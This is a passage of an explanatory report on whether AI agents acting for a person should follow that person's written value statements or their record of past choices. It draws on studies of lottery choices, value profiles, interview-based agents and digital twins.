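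A person may also misunderstand their own reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. In a 2024 study by Eastwick and colleagues, both men and women underestimated how much looks affected their opinion of a partner. Such mistakes are a particular problem for value documents, which consist largely of reasons. Joan may know that she'd vote for the apartments but give the agent the wrong reason, which it then applies to the next measure.

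In other cases there may be no settled preference to report. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences on the spot. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) tested the same 1,507 adults with six behavioural methods and found that their risk preferences were inconsistent across methods. An agent can't discover a true preference by collecting more such answers, because each answer depends partly on the method.

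Finally, a statement may not cover the circumstances of a decision. Suppose the council plans to pay for the new apartments' water pipes by cancelling Joan's bus route. Joan never wrote whether homes or buses mattered more to her, so she may vote no without having changed any of the values on her page. Lack of means can have a similar effect. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal takes more effort when time and money are short. An agent would be wrong to conclude that these people cared less about their health.

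### The case for choices

Economists have traditionally trusted choices because, unlike most survey answers, they have consequences. Choices can also reflect preferences that the person never put into words, such as the traveller's dislike of long layovers. And if an agent follows a person's choices, nobody else has to decide what is good for them. Beshears and colleagues accept relying on choices in simple cases, such as a child choosing chocolate ice cream over vanilla, where there is little reason to look for a deeper preference.

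A choice often depends on who designed the options. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how workers joined a retirement savings plan. When workers had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after starting the job. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, between 86% and 96% were. An agent that learned from these records would infer that most workers didn't want to save, or that nearly all of them did, depending on whether their employer enrolled them automatically. In lecture slides, Laibson (2010) lists participation rates of 50% when workers only had to tick a box, 70% when they felt they had to choose, and 90% when enrolment was automatic, then asks which shows the real preference.

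Beshears and colleagues name five conditions under which choices are likely to mislead:

- **Passive choice:** The person accepted whatever happened by default.
- **Complexity:** The options were hard to understand or compare.
- **Little experience:** The person had few chances to learn from mistakes.
- **Marketing:** A seller influenced the choice.
- **Delay:** The costs and benefits came at different times.

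An agent that learns from a person's record could check each decision against this list. Experience is often the easiest condition to check. New credit card holders pay about five times as much in fees as people who have had an account for at least four years, and each time they pay a fee, they become a third less likely to pay it again the next month. An agent trained only on someone's first few months with a card might conclude that they don't mind paying late fees, even though their later record shows that they do.

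Large amounts of data do not solve the problem. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), using a mathematical model of a media platform's user. One part of the user's mind deliberates about what is worth their time, while another acts on impulse and may keep scrolling after the deliberate part would have stopped. The platform's only goal is to make the user happy, but it can measure only how long they stay.

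A longer visit can mean that the content got better or that it got harder to put down. These call for opposite responses, but the platform can't distinguish them by the length of the visit. In the model, some ways of increasing the time people spend on the platform make them happier and others make them less happy. A personal agent that learned Joan's tastes from her browsing would have the same difficulty, even if its developer wasn't trying to keep her online.

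### The case for considered statements

A person writing a value document can take their time, think about several parts of life together, and leave out what they regret. They can also correct the document later, for example by deleting a sentence that the agent keeps misreading, whereas they can't change what they bought in the past. If the agent's authority comes from the person's permission, there is a good argument for following the account they approved over one that a program inferred from their purchase records.

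Writing in a calm moment protects people from temptation, but it also keeps them from feeling what they would have to give up to do what they promise. The evidence on payments suggests that people give these sacrifices too little weight. A considered statement is also only as reliable as the thought that went into it, and Joan may think harder about buying a used car than about any sentence on her page.

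Beshears and colleagues take a position between the two. They would not accept self-reports at face value, but they think a good account of a person's decisions should explain both what the person does and what they say. They also suggest giving a choice more weight when the person says they are confident about it. In one study, investors who chose low-fee funds tended to be more confident in their decision than investors who chose similar funds with high fees. An agent could apply this by asking Joan which of her past decisions she would make again.

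Beshears and colleagues, however, are trying to identify a person's interests, while Joan's agent has to decide as she would. That could mean as she would at the time, tired and with a salesman in front of her, or as she would after thinking it over. Choices are better evidence of what she would do at the time, and considered statements are better evidence of what she would do on reflection, so the principal needs to say which she means.

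### The smoker and the donor

A smoker may write that she wants to quit but still buy a packet every morning. An agent predicting whether she'll smoke tomorrow should rely on what she buys, but if she has asked it to run her life the way she wants it to go, it should give more weight to her statement. Smoking meets at least one of the conditions under which choices are a poor guide to what people want, because the pleasure is immediate and most of the harm comes decades later.

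A smoker's behaviour may also be more divided than her daily packet of cigarettes suggests. Beshears and colleagues cite a 2000 survey of American smokers in which 70% said they wanted to quit. In the previous year, 41% had stopped for at least a day to try to quit, then started again. Those attempts were also choices, and they took effort, but an agent that counted only purchases would miss them.

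Suppose a man says in a survey that he would give $100 a year to the local food bank, but gives $40 when a volunteer asks for a donation. Here the agent should go by the $40. He could say $100 without paying anything, and the answer made him look generous. The decision to give was also simple, with no delayed harm that he might have overlooked. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that people overstate what they would pay by more when the money goes to something that benefits the public.

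The smoker and the donor both say one thing and do another, so an agent can't use the size of the gap to decide whether to follow their words or their actions. It has to look for the cause, and one way is to offer the person a commitment that is hard to undo. The saver who gives the future half weight would accept one in advance, since her plan looks worthwhile until the day comes. A smoker with the same problem might agree to let the agent block cigarette purchases for a month. The agent could suggest that the donor set up an automatic payment of $100. If he agrees, he may have just been forgetting to give, but if he declines, he probably never wanted to give that much.

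The test can mislead, because a smoker who wants to quit may still refuse out of fear that she'll fail.

Joan's vote on the apartments involves less temptation than cigarettes and less immediate cost than a donation. Self-control and overstated generosity are minor worries here, so the agent has good reason to rely on her page. Its main difficulty is the petition she signed last year against a block on her own street. Her page discusses the town but not her street, so she may have meant both the page and the petition. If the new measure covers her street, the petition is the agent's only direct evidence about that part of the measure, even if she signed with a neighbour watching.

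## Does a written statement or a record of choices predict a person better?

Joan's agent has a page she wrote and a petition she signed. To predict what she will do next, the agent needs to know which kind of evidence is the better guide, which is a separate question from which should prevail. Ellis and Huang compared the two kinds by collecting both from the same people. Choices predicted better, but only by three percentage points, and a model given no information about the person came within nine points of the score for choices.

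### The lottery experiment

In early 2026, 296 American adults completed an online study in which they chose between lotteries. Each lottery listed prizes and the chance of winning each one. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 of them, leaving out six people whose instructions contained nothing about their preferences (one had written only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the instruction box and so might not have written it themselves.

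The average session lasted 27 minutes. Its main steps were:

1. The participant chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
2. The participant wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
3. The participant decided whether an agent should receive the 13 choices or the instructions.
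4. The participant made 13 new choices, any of which could determine their bonus.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, then predicted the new choices, once from the old choices and once from the instructions. Three other predictors provided a comparison:

| What the predictor used | Match rate | Gain over no information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | |
| The person's own instructions | 71% | 6 points |
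| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% | 8 points |
| The 13 choices | 74% | 9 points |
| The 13 choices, in a standard formula for attitudes to risk | 75% | 10 points |

Over 13 decisions, Claude predicted about 0.8 more correctly with the instructions than with no information, and about 1.2 more with the choices. An agent with the choices would therefore get about one more decision right in every 33 than an agent with the instructions.

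That gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared in every type of question. On two easy questions, where one lottery was much better than the other, Claude matched 99% of decisions when it used the record of choices and 95% when it used the written instructions. On the other eleven questions, it matched about 70% using the choices and 66% using the instructions. The errors on easy questions may come from reading instructions literally. An agent might follow the instruction "go for the highest prize" even when the chance of winning it is tiny, though the person who wrote it probably wouldn't.

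The formula in the last row estimates how much a person dislikes risk, then predicts that they will choose the lottery worth more to someone who dislikes risk that much. Its one-point lead over Claude could be chance. A more elaborate formula gave similar results, so 13 choices may not contain much more information about the next 13. We can't tell how close these scores are to the highest possible, because the second set repeated no question exactly, so we don't know how often people would give the same answer twice.

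### Why two choices were enough

Ellis and Huang also gave Claude only a few of the old choices. With two easy ones, it matched 68% of the new decisions, fewer than with the instructions. With two harder ones, it did about as well as with the instructions. Each further choice helped less than the one before.

A choice is informative when people disagree about it. If nearly everyone prefers a sure $20 to a sure $10, an agent learns almost nothing about Joan from seeing that she does too. If people divide evenly between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, her choice distinguishes her from half of them. Many lottery choices depend on how willing a person is to take risks, so an agent can roughly predict the rest of Joan's from her answers to two good questions.

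Someone helping Joan with her value document could describe two housing proposals that divide the town, ask how she would vote on each, and attach her answers to the document. Researchers have used sample choices in a similar way to predict patients' decisions about treatment.

### Why the instructions were weaker

The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words. To test whether instructions predicted less well simply because they were in words, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 choices and asked it to write the instructions instead. An agent that read Claude's version matched 73% of the new decisions, not reliably different from the 74% it matched when given the choices themselves. A text can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in 13 choices, although the participants' own texts conveyed less of it.

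The two sets of instructions used different vocabulary. Words such as "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the participants' versions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's. (The expected value of a lottery is its average payout, which participants could see on the screen.)

Claude worked from the participants' choices, so its instructions were a record of those choices in another form, and their advantage doesn't show that the participants could have done better by thinking harder. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long, which may explain part of that advantage. Not every model writes instructions this useful. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, reached a match rate of 71% with its own instructions and 74% with Claude's.

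Ellis and Huang offer a second piece of evidence that poor writing was to blame. The gap between the two agents' scores tended to be smaller when a participant's instructions more closely resembled Claude's. But resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

### Preferences that are hard to describe

Some people were harder to predict from either source. They tended to be those whose choices followed a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Here is an example with invented prizes and probabilities from the experiment:

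- First choice: $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40.
- Second choice: a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40.

The second pair is the same as the first, except that every chance of winning is a quarter as large. Many people choose a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40 in the first pair, but a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30 in the second. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, reducing both chances by the same proportion should not change anyone's preference. If Joan prefers the certain $30 in the first pair, she should also prefer the 25% chance of $30 in the second.

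Suppose Joan chooses this way and writes "I play it safe". An agent that relies on this statement will predict her first choice correctly but not her second. To be accurate, she would have to write that she takes a guaranteed prize when there is one and otherwise goes for the larger prize. An agent could infer this rule from her choices even if she has never noticed it.

Ellis and Huang checked each person's old choices for four such reversals, counting those in the opposite direction too. A quarter of the participants had none, and 23% had three or four. Their estimates imply these match rates:

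| Reversals | From the instructions | From the choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% |
| All four | 61% | 68% |

They suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Carelessness may also play a part. Someone who chose every lottery by flipping a coin would show two of the four reversals on average, and nobody could predict their next choices. But carelessness should lower both scores by about the same amount, and the score from instructions fell further, which complicated preferences explain better.

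### When the two sources conflict

The agent with the choices and the agent with the instructions made different predictions on 25 of every 100 decisions. Each decision had only two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The agent with the choices predicted 3 more decisions correctly per 100, so it must have been right on about 14 of the 25, and the other agent on about 11.

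The two sources agreed on the other 75 decisions and were right on about 60 of them, or 80%. So when Joan's page and her record support the same prediction, her agent has some reason for confidence. When they conflict, predictions from her record are right only about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. An agent that always knew which source to trust would have predicted 85% of all decisions correctly.

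Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found similar results overall, except when a person's choices and instructions conflicted. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Joan could therefore give the same page and the same petition to two companies' agents and get opposite votes. Ellis and Huang link the difference to training, since Anthropic's methods prioritize a user's stated goals in a way that OpenAI's do not, but they did not test that explanation.

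People were not good at telling whether their choices or their written instructions would produce the better agent. The agent given their choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent given their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% had picked the better agent, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had picked the agent given their choices, 62% would have been right.

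Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. Those who handed over their instructions expected the instructions to predict better, but on average the choices did. Those who handed over their choices correctly expected the choices to predict better but greatly overestimated the difference.

The test was hard, though. The two agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 decisions, so luck often determined which agent predicted more of them correctly. Even someone who knew which source generally predicted them better would sometimes have picked the one that did worse on these decisions.

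### How far the lottery result extends

Choices between lotteries are easy to learn from because every option comes with exact numbers and the new questions were close variations on the old ones. Two of them were the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large. Joan's record, by contrast, is a single petition about one block on one street, and the next measure may differ from it in many ways.

The experiment also put written statements at a disadvantage, because most participants wrote only a sentence or two. Joan's page is several times longer. The extra detail might help an agent, or might give it more sentences to misapply.

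Everything also happened within half an hour, so nobody's circumstances changed between the old choices and the new ones, and nobody had time to forget what they had written. Lotteries offer few chances to look generous and little temptation, so two common reasons why people act differently from what they say were mostly absent. Ellis and Huang name both reasons as subjects for further research. Where those reasons matter, past choices could predict better than written statements by much more than three points.

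### The same goal in different words

An agent in the lottery experiment could do badly because its principal had complicated preferences or because the principal wrote poor instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra removed the first possibility by giving all participants the same goal of getting the best price for a used Toyota through an agent that bargained with other participants' agents. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for both roles and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

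When AI agents bargained for people, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves under the same rules. The wording of the instructions, converted into numbers, accounted for 63% of the variation. Participants' measured characteristics accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

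The bargaining experiment measured how well agents bargained, not how accurately they represented people's views. But if people with identical goals get such different results, two residents with identical views on housing may also get agents of very different quality. The lottery experiment is consistent with this, since the gap between choices and instructions was smaller for people who were comfortable with AI. A town that accepts votes from agents might therefore represent residents who write fluently more accurately than everyone else.

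### Letting a model write the description

If people find it hard to describe their own preferences, a model can write the description for them, as Claude did with the lottery choices. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested this approach on several kinds of judgment, including political opinions and ratings of offensive text. They call the description a value profile. Their method has four steps:

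1. Divide each person's judgments at random into two groups.
2. Give the first group to a language model, the encoder, which writes a list of values and beliefs that the person may hold. The instructions allow it to speculate but tell it to keep the list general enough to apply to other situations.
3. Give the list and a new question to a second model, the decoder, which states a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half.
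4. Compare these probabilities with the person's real answers in the second group.

To measure how much the profile helped, they also trained a decoder that received no information about the person. Each prediction earns a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the person's real answer. A confident correct prediction has a penalty near zero, and a confident wrong one has a large penalty. Then:

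usable information = average penalty without the profile − average penalty with it

On an American opinion survey, the decoder's average penalty was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with a profile, and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's own answers. The profile therefore provided 0.117 units of usable information and the answers provided 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the usable information in the answers.

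Converted back into probabilities, the penalties mean that the decoder gave the person's real answer a typical probability of 37% with no information, 42% with the profile and 44% with the answers themselves.

The profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in all four of the study's large datasets. Three of these contain judgments by real people:

| What people judged | Correct with no information | With demographics | With a value profile | With the person's own judgments | Information kept by the profile |
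|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| Toxic conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |

The profiles kept 70% of the information, but that is a share of a modest gain. For hate speech and toxic conversations, they raised accuracy by only about four points. For political questions they raised it by eight, but eleven facts about the person, such as party, religion and income, did slightly better. As with the lotteries, a few examples were as useful as a written description. Matching the profile took eight of a person's own answers for political questions and between four and eight for the other two subjects.

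Sorensen and colleagues also replaced each person's profile with the best fit from a set of eight. For political questions and toxic conversations, the shared profiles kept at least as much information as the individual ones, so much of the information the decoder used was probably about which broad group a person belonged to. For hate speech, the eight profiles kept 46% of the information, compared with 76% for the individual ones.

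The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the quality of the model that writes the profiles. When a smaller model wrote the profiles for toxic conversations, the predictions were slightly worse than with no profile.

### Inferred values and written values

A model inferred each person's value profile from their judgments, and none of the people in these datasets wrote or approved their own profile. Sorensen and colleagues describe the profiles as guesses. They warn that different sets of values could lead to the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They think it might be better for people to create their own profiles, perhaps through interviews, but they did not test this.

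The 70% figure measures how much is preserved when a model summarises a record of judgments. Joan's own page isn't a summary of any record, so we can't use the figure to judge how well it would work. The lottery experiment is a better guide because it compared both kinds of text, and the participants' own instructions did slightly worse than Claude's.

The fourth dataset suggests how well written statements can predict judgments in the best case. Its "raters" are single values, rights or duties, such as individual liberty, each with its own set of moral judgments, so the researchers knew which value lay behind each set. The decoder predicted 80.1% of the judgments correctly when given the true value, 77.3% when given an inferred profile, and 77.9% when given up to 32 sample judgments.

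So a short statement can predict a person's decisions better than a long record of their choices if the statement is complete and correct. Such a statement is much easier to write for a rater who holds one value than for Joan, who has dozens and may not know how she ranks them.

Profiles do have an advantage over a raw record because their subject can read them. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the decoder used the plain meaning of the words by asking another model to match two profiles with two sets of predictions. For example, when the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, a profile that stressed individual liberty matched the answer "moral", and one that put the collective good first matched "immoral". The model matched the pairs correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, so changing a profile's wording should usually change the predictions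 in the way a reader would expect. Joan could take a profile that a model inferred from her past decisions, delete what she doesn't recognise, and sign the rest.

### Different principles can predict equally well

Before signing, Joan would need to consider whether the profile gives her actual reasons, because a profile that predicts her decisions well may still be wrong about why she makes them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that infers a list of principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Two models, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini, each drew up a list from the same dataset, then used their own lists to predict which answers people had preferred in new pairs.

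Predictions were correct 65.7% of the time with DeepSeek's list and 66.0% with GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 50% for guessing. But the lists had little in common. DeepSeek's principles favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern, paid attention to relationships, or stayed in character. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice about managing cash flow.

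Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of lists because the scores were so close, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often. The choices also came from many people, and neither list describes any one of them. But the same problem could easily arise with one person's record, which is usually much smaller. One model might conclude from Joan's petition that she wants to protect her street, and another that she objects to the council rushing things. Both explanations fit the petition, but they lead to opposite votes on a block for her street that the council has spent three years discussing. Only Joan can say which is right, and the earlier evidence on how people explain their own choices suggests that even she may be mistaken.

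A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues applied each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle that applied to a pair counted as one vote, and the majority decided the answer. The two methods gave the same answer on only 73% of the pairs.

Joan's page has the same gap. Her wish for homes that young families can afford favours the apartment measure, while her distrust of developers and her view that the council rushes things count against it. If all three count equally, she would oppose the measure. If young families matter more to her than anything else on the page, she would support it. Her page doesn't show how much each concern matters to her, so the model has to decide how to weigh them.

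Models also disagreed about what individual principles meant. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. When a single model judged the same pairs twice, it gave the same answer about 81% of the time. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from differences in how the models read the text.

Better wording helped with some of this. Clifford and colleagues showed models where the principles had failed, then had them discard weak ones and rewrite others, often by adding an exception that began with "unless". The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 61% to 65%, and its agreement with the model that read the whole list rose from 73% to 78%. The models still disagreed about as often as before. Joan could add a similar exception by writing that she distrusts developers unless they commit to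 homes young families can afford.

Another remedy is to give the agent only the relevant part of the document. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used profiles that, unlike those of Sorensen and colleagues, came from people's own answers to a questionnaire about 19 basic values. A model then gave advice on dilemmas in which values conflicted. It received either the person's full profile or only the two relevant values that mattered most to the person, plus up to two relevant ones that mattered less to them than average.

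A second model rated which values the advice expressed. These ratings correlated with the person's own priorities at 0.29 with the full profile, 0.37 with the selected values, and 0.13 with no personal information. Human readers noticed a smaller effect. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the two selected values at 4.62 in the personalised advice and 4.44 in the ordinary advice.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the values expressed in advice and did not try to predict anyone's choices. An agent voting on the apartments might do better with three sentences from Joan's page than with the whole page, but only if it picks the right sentences.

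## How well do models predict particular people from interviews and questionnaires?

Several research teams have given models far more information than a page like Joan's, using hours of interviews or answers to hundreds of questions, and then had the models predict how the same people would answer something new. Some teams found that the personal information improved predictions a lot, while others found almost no improvement. Much of the difference depends on how closely the information relates to the new questions.

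### Agents built from interviews

Park and colleagues built their agents from interviews of about two hours, in which an AI interviewer asked each participant about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

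In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that the agents' accuracy on the survey was 85% of the participants' retest consistency. Kinzinger and Hartmann quote 83% from a 2026 revision, in which agents given only demographics reached 74%. The latest revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw match rates on 150 survey questions:

| What the model received | Match rate | Share of the gap closed |
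|---|---|---|
| A paragraph that the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

The last column shows how far the agents got from 59.3%, the score for always giving the most common answer, toward 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. With both sources, the agents got about 109 of the 150 questions right. Always giving the most common answer got 89 right, and participants repeated 119 of their own answers.

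The paragraph in the first row is the study's closest match to Joan's page, and it was almost useless for prediction. Participants wrote it as a general introduction, covering their background, personality and demographics, so a page about values might do better. But a short self-description can leave out most of the information a model needs to predict what someone will do.

The paragraph's length was probably not the main problem. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviewers ask about things people might not think to mention, which may be why even a fifth of an interview was much more useful than a paragraph. Someone helping Joan could interview her for twenty minutes and attach the transcript to her page.

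The model took some answers directly from the interview transcripts and inferred others. The transcripts contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, even after the researchers had removed survey questions similar to the interviewer's. For about four in ten, the transcripts gave the model some basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

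Interviews also helped agents predict personality scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, agents given only demographics were off by 0.65 points on average, the same error as predicting the average score for everyone. Agents given both interviews and survey answers were off by 0.47 points. When participants retook the test, their scores differed from their first ones by 0.30 points.

Three of the study's authors later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and ran the first analyses before founding the company, but the revisions came afterwards.

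### Choices with money at stake

The economic games, played for real money, are closer to decisions than the survey is. Participants divided a sum of money and decided whether to trust a partner, pay into a common fund, or cooperate with someone when betrayal would earn more.

Personal information did not help the agents predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers together. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, which is like being wrong by $2.80 when guessing how someone would divide $10.

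The extra information may even have made the agents worse. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.56 with demographics and between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews, survey answers or both, though the drop for interviews alone could be due to chance. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games. Its error was only 0.24, but that was because it gave nearly everyone the same answer, so it would not help distinguish generous people from selfish ones.

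Park and colleagues blame the models' tendency to choose whatever earns the most. They also suspect that interviews show what values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This fits the evidence that people overstate what they would pay. Joan's vote partly resembles the games if new apartments could lower the value of her house. The agent might predict her vote better if it also had a record of what she has done when her principles cost her money.

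### Twins built from 500 answers

Park and colleagues keep their interviews private, so other researchers cannot build agents from them. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public alternative, Twin-2K-500. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They also took part in classic experiments on errors of judgement and said whether they would buy 40 products at various prices.

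The researchers held back the experiments and the purchases, 88 questions in all, and gave a model the rest of the answers. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 59.2% for random answers and 81.7% for people answering the same questions again. Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives the reported 88%. Other models and ways of presenting the data scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Ahn and colleagues later found that predicting the average answer for everyone would have done better than the twins.

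The twins also made some large errors in the same direction. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of the people they represented. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

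One of these errors would matter in a vote. About 45% of people supported more deportations of immigrants who were in the country illegally, compared with 26% of their twins. So at least 19 in every 100 people supported the policy when their twins did not. If the twins had voted for them, those people's support would not have been counted, even though each twin had the person's answers to hundreds of questions.

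### Nineteen further studies

A model may do well on a famous experiment because its training data included the results. Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 further studies, many of which used new material. They registered the studies in advance and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each of the 1,784 people who took part.

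| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, twins with a person's full record would be wrong by 1.51 points on average, twins with only demographics by 1.52, and the model with no personal information by 1.60. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. If a person answered 500 questions for such an agent, its predictions would be about as accurate, on average, as if they had filled in a short demographic form.

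The correlation improved, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the relation between height and intelligence. The correlation was higher on questions about cognitive skills, personality and people's dealings with technology. It was lower on politics, which is a problem for an agent that votes, and on questions where one answer makes a person look better.

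Changing the method made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original dataset. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with random variation turned off. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked roughly as well.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five.

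The first, insufficient individuation, means that the twins resembled each other too much. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, twins' answers varied less than people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer of a model with no personal information, but by 0.252 from the real person's answer.

These comparisons make the twins look a little worse than they are. People in Twin-2K-500 differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18, so even an excellent twin would often be closer to another model's steady answer than to the person's. A good forecaster who knows little about someone should also stay close to the average, so low variation, though a serious fault in a simulated population, may be appropriate for an agent predicting one person.

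In the second distortion, stereotyping, a twin relies too much on the groups a person belongs to. Twins with a full record were only 0.132 from twins that had just the 14 demographic facts. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of the particular woman it represents. Joan's agent might likewise treat her as a typical retired homeowner, and typical homeowners may oppose apartments.

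Third, the twins represented some people better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In a vote, the residents furthest from the political centre would be more likely to have an agent that misrepresented them. Some of this gap may arise because some groups answer less consistently than others when they retake a survey. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points in retest consistency between education groups, and a smaller gap of 2.7 points in the accuracy of their best agents.

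Fourth, the twins leaned toward particular opinions. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that most people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone. They were also more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants and less bothered by targeted advertising. An agent with these leanings might trust developers more than Joan would, or overestimate how much tax she would pay for better buses.

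The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins knew facts that their human counterparts did not, and avoided common human mistakes. In a new experiment, people tended to keep the default option, but the twins did not. The twins did strongly favor the default in a well-known experiment on the same effect, probably because the model had learned the published result. An agent's success on famous experiments is therefore poor evidence that it will copy a person's habits in an unfamiliar situation.

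The effect of such errors on a particular result is hard to guess. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The average response to the treatment fell within the experts' margin of error in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins. So even a principal who knows a lot about human behaviour may be wrong about what their agent will do.

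### Why the results look so different

Park and colleagues reported a score of 85% and Toubia and colleagues 88%, where the score is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers on a retest. Peng and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.2, which can't be compared directly with those scores. Dividing their accuracy of 0.748 by the 81.7% consistency from Twin-2K-500, a rough substitute for a retest on the new questions, gives 92%. This is the highest of the three scores, although the correlation made the study look the most discouraging. But the same calculation gives 90% for a model with no information about the person.

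The correlations are not comparable either, because Park and colleagues compute them across questions and Peng and colleagues across people.

Interviews and survey answers raised Park and colleagues' match rate 12 points above the rate from demographics, while 500 answers raised accuracy in Peng and colleagues' study by only 0.2 points. The studies used different measures, but they also asked models to predict different things, which probably explains much of this gap. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, which people also discussed in the interviews. Peng and colleagues used answers to personality and reasoning questions to predict reactions to particular articles, job adverts and online fees, which are much less closely related to those answers.

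Results from conventional statistical models support this explanation. The decision trees that Park and colleagues trained matched 72.6% of answers, about the same as the best agents' 72.8%. Peng and colleagues trained a similar method, XGBoost, on the full records, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people's answers to each question. The personal data in Peng and colleagues' study therefore contained much less that any of these methods could use.

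The type of personal data also affected the distortions. On the General Social Survey, an agent given only demographics matched a model with no personal information on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. An agent given interviews and survey answers matched that model on 64% and the person on 73%. Agents with this richer data also agreed slightly more often with the person than with a demographic stereotype, and showed almost no political lean. Richer data roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions that Park and colleagues measured, but had no effect on hyper-rationality in the games.

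The same agent could therefore predict some of Joan's votes well and others poorly. If it had a transcript of her talking about rents, buses and her street, it would probably predict her vote on the apartment measure fairly well, but the transcript might be almost no help with a measure about library opening hours.

### The case for the twins

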